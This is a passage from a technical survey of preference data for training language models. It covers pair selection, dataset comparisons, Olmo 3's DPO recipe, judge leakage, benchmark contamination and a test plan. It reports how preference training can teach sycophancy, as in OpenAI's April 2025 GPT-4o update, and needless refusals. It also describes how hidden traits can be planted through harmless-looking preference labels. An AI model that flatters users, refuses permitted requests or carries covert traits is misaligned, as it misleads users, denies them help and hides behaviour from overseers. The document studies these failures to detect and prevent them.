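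Training on the best 10% of UltraFeedback, about 6,000 pairs, gave AlpacaEval scores 3 to 8 points higher than training on all of it, across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. In iterative DPO, using a quarter of each round's pairs gained about 3 points more than using all of them. But if both runs make the same number of passes, training on a tenth of the pairs takes a tenth of the updates, so part of the gain may come from stopping earlier. AlpacaEval measures only chat, and other abilities may need more data.

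### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

In online DPO, a developer could save money by choosing which pairs to send to the judge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The selection method first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest margin in either direction. The comparison runs used the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

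Selecting pairs did not consistently improve win rate over choosing them at random, and each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B did better with random pairs.

The exception was Gemma-2B, the most fragile of the models. When the team trained it to be harmless, some runs on random pairs collapsed, and its average score on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge. With selected pairs, the score hardly changed. Selection may therefore be a useful safeguard for weak models, though a developer could also just check for collapse and restart training.

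These results are compatible with those of Deng and colleagues, who selected pairs after labelling and could therefore remove the ones whose labels looked wrong. Oh and colleagues had to choose pairs without knowing the labels. They also tested only one selection method, so another might do better.

### Five open datasets with the same training settings

Datasets are hard to compare across papers because each team trains a different model in a different way. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on five open datasets, keeping each model's settings the same for every dataset. The two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, had already been through SFT on the Tülu 3 data and were trained for one pass through each dataset. Among the datasets, TuluDPO is the Tülu 3 preference data, ORPO (named after a training method) is a mixture of other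 open datasets, and HelpSteer is HelpSteer2. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the rejected response is a program with bugs added on purpose.

The table gives averages over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, maths and code. The "filtered" columns give results after removing training pairs in which a reward model scored the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one.

| Dataset | Pairs | Llama | Llama, filtered | Qwen | Qwen, filtered |
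|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 50.1 | – | 56.6 | – |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO | 44,218 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

TuluDPO did best on both models, and also on six others with 1 to 8 billion parameters. But TuluDPO is 26 times the size of HelpSteer. At 128 pairs per update, one pass takes about 2,130 updates on TuluDPO and only 83 on HelpSteer, so the HelpSteer models had little chance to change. The ranking is a fair guide to which dataset to download, but finding out which has the best pairs would require a test with 10,000 pairs from each.

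The benefit of extra pairs also seems to shrink quickly. ORPO has less than a sixth as many pairs as TuluDPO but brought about half of TuluDPO's gain on Llama and two thirds on Qwen.

The mix of tasks also matters. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 57.9 to 70.7, higher than any other dataset did. But it lowered Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. Qwen's ARC score stayed about the same, so the damage from narrow data depends on the model.

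In four of the five datasets, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a planted bug is easier to recognise than a slightly worse essay. Disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since the reward model makes mistakes too and many of these pairs are near-ties. Still, dropping the disputed pairs raised the average in all ten comparisons in the table. On Llama, the gain from HelpSteer rose from 0.35 points to 1.27, even with fewer pairs and fewer updates. So at least some of the disputed pairs do harm, and the benefit of removing them outweighs the loss of data.

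### How UltraMix was selected

Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets into one, UltraMix. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled each prompt's task, difficulty and quality, and the reward model scored both responses. The selection went as follows:

1. Keep a pair if the prompt is good or excellent and not very easy, and the chosen response has the higher reward.
2. Within each dataset, drop the quarter of the remaining pairs whose chosen responses have the lowest rewards. For Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth, so that code doesn't dominate.
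3. Where a prompt appears more than once, keep the copy with the highest-scoring chosen response. This left 170,000 pairs.
4. Add back high-reward pairs, mainly in maths and code, which brought the total to 187,000.
5. Add high-reward pairs for information-seeking and reasoning, even if the prompt is only average, which brought it to 190,000.

The last two steps responded to a weakness in the first version, which did worse than TuluDPO on code and instruction-following.

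| Training data | Llama | Qwen | Average of six other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 41.2 |
| TuluDPO, 273,000 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 | 44.2 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 45.3 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 45.6 |

The final version beat TuluDPO on all eight models with 30% fewer pairs. The team adjusted the recipe after seeing Llama's and Qwen's scores on these same benchmarks, so the gains of 2.1 and 2.5 points on those two models are probably inflated. The average gain of 1.4 points on the other six is a better estimate of what another developer could expect.

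Most of UltraMix (81%) comes from a single dataset, TuluDPO. Dropping the disputed pairs from TuluDPO raised Llama's score to 54.9, achieving almost half of the gain. That filter is a sensible place to start for a developer who wants much of the benefit with little work.

The last step came with another 0.7 points on Llama, but this doesn't show that the 3,000 extra pairs were unusually valuable, because more of the data changed than that. The shares that the team reports for each source imply that the step added about 12,000 pairs from TuluDPO and removed about 9,000 from UltraFeedback, perhaps because the two contain many of the same prompts.

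The filters also depend on one another. Without the reward filter, the full recipe gave Llama a score of only 52.9, worse than TuluDPO. Using the reward filter alone gave an even lower score, 51.7, although the same filter had improved each dataset separately. This may be because filtering the whole pool by reward alone keeps far more of the code pairs that had hurt Llama's performance before.

Djuhera and colleagues argue that whether the chosen response really is better matters more than the size of the reward gap. On the newer HelpSteer3 data, keeping only the pairs with the largest gaps lowered average scores by about 1% for Llama and 0.7% for Qwen, while keeping every correctly ordered pair worked better. A similar comparison on the main data is hard to trust because one set of results is identical to those for the 170,000-pair UltraMix on every benchmark, probably because of a copying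 error. Deng and colleagues found that large gaps help, but they measured the gap in two ways and tested mainly chat.

UltraMix cut the time to train Llama on eight GPUs from 11 hours to 8. Grading more than 400,000 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter model probably used more compute than this saved. The grading is still worthwhile for the better scores, or if many people will reuse the dataset.

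### Olmo 3's preference stage as a worked recipe

UltraMix reuses existing responses, whereas Ettinger and colleagues generated new ones for Olmo 3 and reported which changes failed. Two of the model's three versions, Think and Instruct, had a preference stage. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly.

For Think, they used only pairs labelled by model size from the two Qwen3 models, because too few open models wrote out their reasoning to make a varied pool. They removed chosen responses that covered irrelevant topics or mentioned other model developers, but didn't filter the rejected ones, since a bad rejected response can still provide a useful contrast. SFT on the chosen responses lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, as the delta learning hypothesis predicts.

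#### Better generators weren't enough

For Instruct, the team first tried to update OLMo 2's judge-labelled data by using newer models in the pool and GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 47.7 | 65.5 |
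| OLMo 2's data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 55.6 | 71.3 |
| Newer pool and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 72.2 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 71.6 |
| The same, with the worst response as rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 | 72.6 |
| Size-labelled pairs only | 57.6 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 79.1 |
| Judge-labelled and size-labelled pairs | 60.4 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 80.0 |

The newer pool did not change the average. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly all of the new models were so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They restored the contrast by making sure that every prompt had some responses from weak models and by always using the worst response as the rejected one. Together these changes added 2 points.

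Chat improved a lot, though, which the average doesn't show. With the newer pool, AlpacaEval rose by 12 points while BBH and instruction-following fell, so a developer who cared only about chat might have called the first attempt a success. The gain in chat fits the earlier evidence from Pan and colleagues that improving the chosen responses helps chat most.

Combining the two kinds of pairs worked better than using either alone. The size-labelled pairs were stronger on maths and the judge-labelled pairs on instruction-following, and the combination kept both strengths. But about 70% of its lead over the size-labelled pairs comes from BBH, where it scored 17 points higher. On the other eight benchmarks, its average lead is about 1 point. The two sources seem to complement each other, but by less than the overall average suggests.

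#### How many pairs, and of what

The best number of pairs depended on the task. With size-labelled pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a maths competition, were still rising at that point. The team therefore tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate and chose the combination that worked best overall.

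These curves may help reconcile the results on size. If chat performance peaks early, a small selected set can beat a large one on AlpacaEval while the large one is still improving maths. Each run made a single pass over the data, so the curves don't separate the effect of more varied pairs from that of more updates.

To choose the mix of prompts, the team started from 100,000 sampled almost evenly from all the sources, with WildChat capped at 35%. They removed one domain at a time, and in other runs combined 50,000 of these prompts with 50,000 from a single domain. The effects were hard to predict; for instance, adding more code prompts lowered the scores on code. This is probably because the benefit depends on how the two responses to a prompt differ, which the prompt's topic doesn't determine. The team then wrote nine candidate mixes by hand and tested them against the even sample. The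 best of the nine scored higher than the even sample, though picking the best of nine favours the hand-made mixes somewhat.

They also added 10,000 multi-turn conversations. A model made some by adding follow-up requests to an existing prompt, and others by writing related questions or paraphrases to serve as earlier turns. The chosen and rejected conversations differed only in the last reply, so an earlier turn couldn't be the reason for the label. The final dataset has about 260,000 pairs.

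#### Shorter answers, and a better model later

In both kinds of pairs, the chosen response tended to be longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs, it was over 500 tokens longer. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the team kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

The length filter lowered scores after DPO, especially in maths, where longer working helps. The team accepted the loss because they preferred the shorter answers when they read them. After reinforcement learning, however, the model with the filter did better than the one without. It also improved more steadily, while the model without the filter tended to become unstable sooner. The team attributes this to the 8,000-token cap on the 7B model's responses during reinforcement learning, since a model that uses fewer tokens per step can fit more reasoning under the cap. This explanation is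 a conjecture, but the result is a good reason not to choose a preference dataset by the scores straight after DPO if more training will follow.

The final training stages raised some scores and lowered others. For the 7B Instruct model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 21.8 to 43.3 and the MATH score from 65.1 to 79.6. Reinforcement learning then raised MATH to 87.3 but lowered AlpacaEval to 40.9. At 32 billion parameters, DPO also lowered the safety score from 92.1 to 88.9. Geng and colleagues saw a larger drop in safety with their own pairs labelled by model size, so safety is worth testing whenever model size decides the label.

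### DPO or reinforcement learning on the same data

The claim that DPO suffers more from poor data than reinforcement learning with a reward model usually comes from two 2024 papers. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained models with both methods on the same preference data. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%. According to Djuhera and colleagues' summary of the dataset comparison, synthetic datasets did better than human-labelled ones, and ratings on several separate qualities did better than a single overall rating.

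This is good evidence that the data matters more than the optimiser. It is weaker evidence that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to data quality, because PPO could have a small advantage on both good and bad data.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues found that DPO's results depended heavily on how much the responses in the data differed from what the policy would generate, and that PPO did better in all their tests. They also showed that DPO can favour responses that the data doesn't cover, as coverage theory predicts.

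The case that DPO is more sensitive to faulty data is fairly strong for responses that don't suit the policy, but much weaker for wrong labels. Djuhera and colleagues argue that bad pairs do harm through the gradient, because near-ties contribute little signal and inconsistent labels push the policy in opposite directions. But a reward model trains on the same pairs with the same kind of loss, so it learns from the same inconsistent labels. Its main protection against random errors is that it only has to rank responses, not write them.

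Systematic errors can do more damage in reinforcement learning, because training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. In Skywork's experiments, reinforcement learning with an older reward model left Llama-3.1-8B worse at chat than SFT alone, while a better reward model improved it considerably. Online DPO has the same weakness, because training on fresh responses protects against gaps in the data but not against a bad judge. When Oh and colleagues used a small, weak reward model as the judge, it preferred some policies in over 90% of comparisons even though their accuracy on general benchmarks had fallen by more than 10 points.

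To test directly whether DPO is more sensitive to data quality than reinforcement learning, researchers could take one dataset, make its labels or responses worse in steps, and train the same policy with each method at every step. If DPO is more sensitive, its scores should fall faster. Olmo 3's results can't replace this test, because its reinforcement learning used different prompts and rewards from its DPO stage.

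Olmo 3 suggests that a developer can use both DPO and reinforcement learning. On tasks that reinforcement learning trained directly, the 7B Think model often performed about equally well with or without DPO first. On AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning didn't improve scores, the model trained with DPO first kept its lead. That model was also more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in 32 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce.

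For a fixed dataset of other models' responses, DPO is the cheaper first step, provided the developer has removed the disputed pairs. If the responses are very different from what the policy writes but the labels are sound, a reward model trained on those labels can score fresh samples from the policy. If the labels are doubtful, changing the optimiser is unlikely to help much, and the money is better spent on a stronger judge.

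## Testing what the data taught the model

After preference training, developers usually have an AI judge compare the new policy's answers with an older policy's. A win rate above 50% may mean that the answers got better, or that the policy picked up traits the judge tends to score highly, especially if the judge or a related model wrote or labelled the training responses. A policy can also win more often overall while acquiring an unwanted trait, such as agreeing with users who are wrong.

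### When the judge is related to the training data

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's scores are inflated when the judge also wrote its training data. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The team then used SFT to train separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three teacher models judged these students against each other on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

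The leakage score compares two students and their two teachers. If $w$ is a student's win rate according to its own teacher and $\bar w$ is its average win rate according to both, the score is

$$\frac{w-\bar w}{\bar w}$$

averaged over the two students. If each of two equally good students wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other, the score is (62 − 50)/50 = 24%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the scores were close to that example, at 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, they were 16.4% and 21.9%. But with GPT-4o and Llama they were only −0.1% and 1.7%, so using one model as both teacher and judge doesn't always distort the result. Perhaps those two models have similar preferences.

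Looser relations between the judge and the model that wrote the data also mattered:

| Relation | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from SFT. With DPO, the score was only 5.2%, and Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to the training method. However, the related model wrote the responses in the SFT test and only chose between two responses in the DPO test. A preference dataset whose chosen responses come from the judge's own family could therefore produce a leakage score above 5.2%.

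Part of the effect comes from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could barely recognise their own students' answers when asked, so a judge can favour a student without identifying it.

*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) distinguishes leakage from a judge's preference for its own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, that preference moved a judge's own answers up by an average of 1.22 places. Leakage is a fault in the experiment rather than in the judge, because related signals guide both training and testing. The remedy is to count only gains that persist under an independent evaluator. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) checks for both problems by comparing the suspect judge's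 scores with those of a control judge from another family. It flags a bias only if the difference goes in the predicted direction and its 95% interval excludes zero.

### Test questions in the training data

A test score can also be misleading when the training data contains the test's questions. Skywork released a set of about 80,000 preference pairs in September 2024. According to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, the set had led to a top score on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, natolambert searched the set and RewardBench for shared runs of seven or more words and found 673 matches, including 297 in code and 233 in maths.

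The overlapping prompts came from a public dataset, and Skywork hadn't copied them from the test. Llama 3.1 405B generated that dataset when given an empty chat template with no request. natolambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts. Synthetic prompts therefore need checking against public tests, even when a model seems to have generated them from scratch.

Some of the matches may be harmless, since seven shared words can come from a stock opening, such as a request to act as a novelist. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs, leaving 77,016, according to a copy of its dataset card on 5radar. The number of matches doesn't show how much the overlap had raised scores, but training the same reward model with and without those pairs would.

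Splitting a single dataset carelessly into training and test sets can cause the same problem. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted people's preferences with 84.5% accuracy. Its data contained every pair twice, once in each order, and the split had put some pairs in the training set and their reversed copies in the test set. When both copies were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy fell to about 60%.

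### What comparisons teach about agreeing

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in human preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF using 23 features, then fitted a model to predict from those features which response people preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favored truthful responses.

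They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was deliberately difficult, because each sycophantic response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under a similar reward model.

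But agreeing with the user is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether each user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +3.4 |
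| Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public site) | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Whether human labels reward flattery depends on who gives them and what the instructions ask for. AI labels can reward it too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model using judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness, and it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rubrics played those values down. They had picked these values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

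Optimisation can amplify a small bias towards agreement, just as it can a judge's slight preference for long answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the formula for the best policy under a given reward. In the simplest case, all responses that agree with a false claim score $g$ higher than all those that correct it. If the policy agreed with probability $p$ before training, it ends up agreeing with probability

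$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{g/\beta}}{p\,e^{g/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

If $p$ is 30%, $g$ is only 0.1 and beta is 0.1, the policy ends up agreeing 54% of the time. A policy that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7%, so training adds little agreement when the model rarely agrees with false claims to begin with. In real data, rewards vary within each group, and a few agreeable responses with very high scores can also increase agreement, even if corrections score higher on average.

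### How much of it comes from the preference stage

Preference training can increase sycophancy but may not be its main source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The table gives their sycophancy scores (%) before and after preference optimisation.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
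| Taking the user's side on matters of opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flattering the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

The score rose in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest increase on matters of opinion, 11.7 points, came later, during RLVR.

These results don't rule out preference data as a source of sycophancy. Much of the SFT data was written by other models that had been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come from that training. An internal measure of sycophancy was also higher for the chosen responses than for the rejected ones in all three models' data. Most of the chosen and rejected labels were based on AI judges or model size, so the results provide little evidence about training on users' approval.

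### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a version of GPT-4o trained on users' approval. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, so OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. A few days earlier, the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published no test of each change alone, so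 how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

OpenAI missed the problem in its tests before launch. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and relied on the users' reaction. This resembles preference leakage, with people in place of the judge, because users' approval was part of both the reward and the test. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to the process and committed to blocking launches over such problems.

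### Needless refusals and a narrower style

Safety data can teach a model to refuse too much. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a program. If a dataset's safety pairs contain only harmful prompts with refusals as the chosen responses, whether a response refuses is enough to predict its label, and these pairs don't teach the policy when a refusal is wrong.

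The remedy is to include pairs in which the refusal is the rejected response. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes doing this for the safe prompts in its safety data, with an ordinary answer as the chosen response and a deliberately produced refusal as the rejected one. The choice of safe prompts matters more than their number. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless examples built around the words and phrases that set off refusals reduced needless refusals more than about 22,000 general examples did. That test used SFT, but the same reasoning should apply to preference pairs.

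Models also copy the style of whoever wrote their data. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a small classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of three teachers a student had learned from, given one of the student's answers. Guessing would be 33% accurate. An ordinary win rate can't detect a loss of variety, because it is computed from one answer to each prompt. A model that tells nearly the same good story every time can still win every comparison. To detect the loss, a developer has to sample several answers to the same prompt and measure how much they differ.

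### When one judge stands in for many people

Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, and the reference model gives each half the time. If a different person labels each pair, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of a blunt answer are $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. At that minimum, the policy is blunt 60% of the time if beta is 1, but 98% of the time if beta is 0.1, even though the labels represented the minority fairly. A single judge that always picks the blunt answer pushes the policy even further toward bluntness.

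Average agreement with people can hide this. If a judge agrees with 90% of the verdicts from four fifths of the annotators but only 50% of those from the rest, its overall agreement is 82%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about judges' tastes, which differ in ways a single accuracy figure doesn't reveal.

Telling the judge to answer as a member of a particular group is not a reliable fix. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), this had little effect on average because it moved the judge closer to some groups and further from others, especially minority groups. Switching judges may not help either. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' views of what is reasonable in legal questions, and found that models matched some demographic groups slightly better than others, with much the same pattern in every model family. The remaining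 option is to ask the group's own members.

### Traits that can't be seen in the data

Some traits can pass through preference data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote lists of numbers that never mentioned an animal, and a second copy of the same model, instructed to love a certain animal, judged which lists were better. DPO on these labels made the first model favour that animal more, and swapping the labels made it favour the animal less.

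Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found similar transfer through a judge's scores in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, and the researchers detected none when the judge came from another model family. That is another reason to choose an unrelated judge, but doing so isn't a complete defence. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* shows that a carefully selected subset of ordinary preference pairs can give a model a new persona or make it answer in a language absent from the subset. It also shows that the same subset works on different kinds of models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy was passed on in this way, and presents a method that recovered a description of the hidden trait from the data.

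The researchers planted all of these traits on purpose, so the results don't show how often traits transfer by accident. The effect is also unreliable. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), which used harmless-looking paraphrases, only two of five traits transferred strongly. Still, reading a dataset isn't enough to clear it, and people also have to test a model trained on it.

### A test plan

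The plan below is for a developer who has augmented a preference dataset and wants to know whether to use it. The sizes are suggestions.

| Part | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 5 seeds on the new data, 5 on the original data | Separates the effect of the data from chance |
| Ordinary prompts, with an unrelated judge | 800 | Measures the win rate |
| Human comparisons | 200 prompts, 3 people each | Checks the judge |
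| Safety prompts | 500 harmful, 500 harmless but alarming | Finds missing and needless refusals |
| Users' claims | 500 false, 500 true | Finds sycophancy and needless contradiction |
| Open-ended prompts | 50, with 10 answers each | Measures variety |

Runs on the original data and runs on the new data should start from the same model and use the same settings and number of updates. Comparing the new policy only with the SFT model would show whether preference training helps, but not whether the augmentation does. If filtering makes the new dataset smaller, a third set of runs on a random subset of the original data, matched in size, is also useful.

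**Sampling error.** If $n$ is the number of prompts and $p$ the true win rate, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 prompts and a win rate of 50%, it is $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or 3.5 percentage points.

| Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.9 |
| 400 | 2.5 | ±4.9 |
| 800 | 1.8 | ±3.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | ±2.2 |

An observed win rate of 55% on 200 prompts is compatible with no improvement. If the true rate is 60%, a test of this size will detect a difference from 50% about four times in five. If the true rate is 55%, the test will miss the difference about seven times in ten, and the developer would need nearly 800 prompts to detect it four times in five. Small tests are even worse at ruling out rare failures. If none of 200 answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1.5%.

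More prompts don't correct a biased judge, and they don't show whether another training run would give the same result.

**Seeds.** If three runs with different seeds give win rates of 54%, 57% and 60%, the average is 57%, with a 95% interval of about ±7.5 points. Five runs with the same spread would narrow the interval to about ±3.7 points. The interval covers only the variation between runs, because every run is tested on the same prompts. Five runs are still too few to detect a hidden trait as faint as those Kim and Choi studied. In their experiments, unrelated drift between runs was 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the signal, and every setting in which they established a transfer had at least 16 pairs of runs.

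The evaluator should come from a model family that neither wrote nor labelled the training data, and it should see each pair in both orders. The judge that labelled the data is worth running too, for comparison. If the win rate is 62% with the labelling judge and 54% with the independent one, much of the apparent gain may be leakage.

The human comparisons should include answers from all five seeds, and the raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. At the 2023 price of $0.67 per label, 600 labels would cost about $400. With 200 prompts, human ratings have the same sampling error as a model's, so they can't confirm a small gain, but they can show whether the judge is reliable on these answers. A small check gives only a rough figure. The 87% agreement in *EUDAIMONIA* came from 90 responses, so it is uncertain by about seven points either way. If only a related judge is available,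 human labels can also help correct it. In one test by Li and colleagues, adjusting the judge with a held-out set of examples cut its bias towards related models from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

**Length and safety.** The developer should report the average length of the answers and the win rate among pairs of similar length. If the policy has become wordier or uses more bullet points, the surface-feature test can show whether the labels encouraged it. The developer also has to score harmful and harmless safety prompts separately, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful ones.

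The sycophancy test also needs true claims, because without them a model that contradicts every user would look ideal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide 3,298 test messages, each labeled with whether the user's claim deserves agreement. The three tests that Yang and colleagues used cover objections, opinions and advice.

The developer should decide before training how large a decline in each check is acceptable. With ten independent checks at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so the developer should retest a bad result on new prompts before discarding the data.
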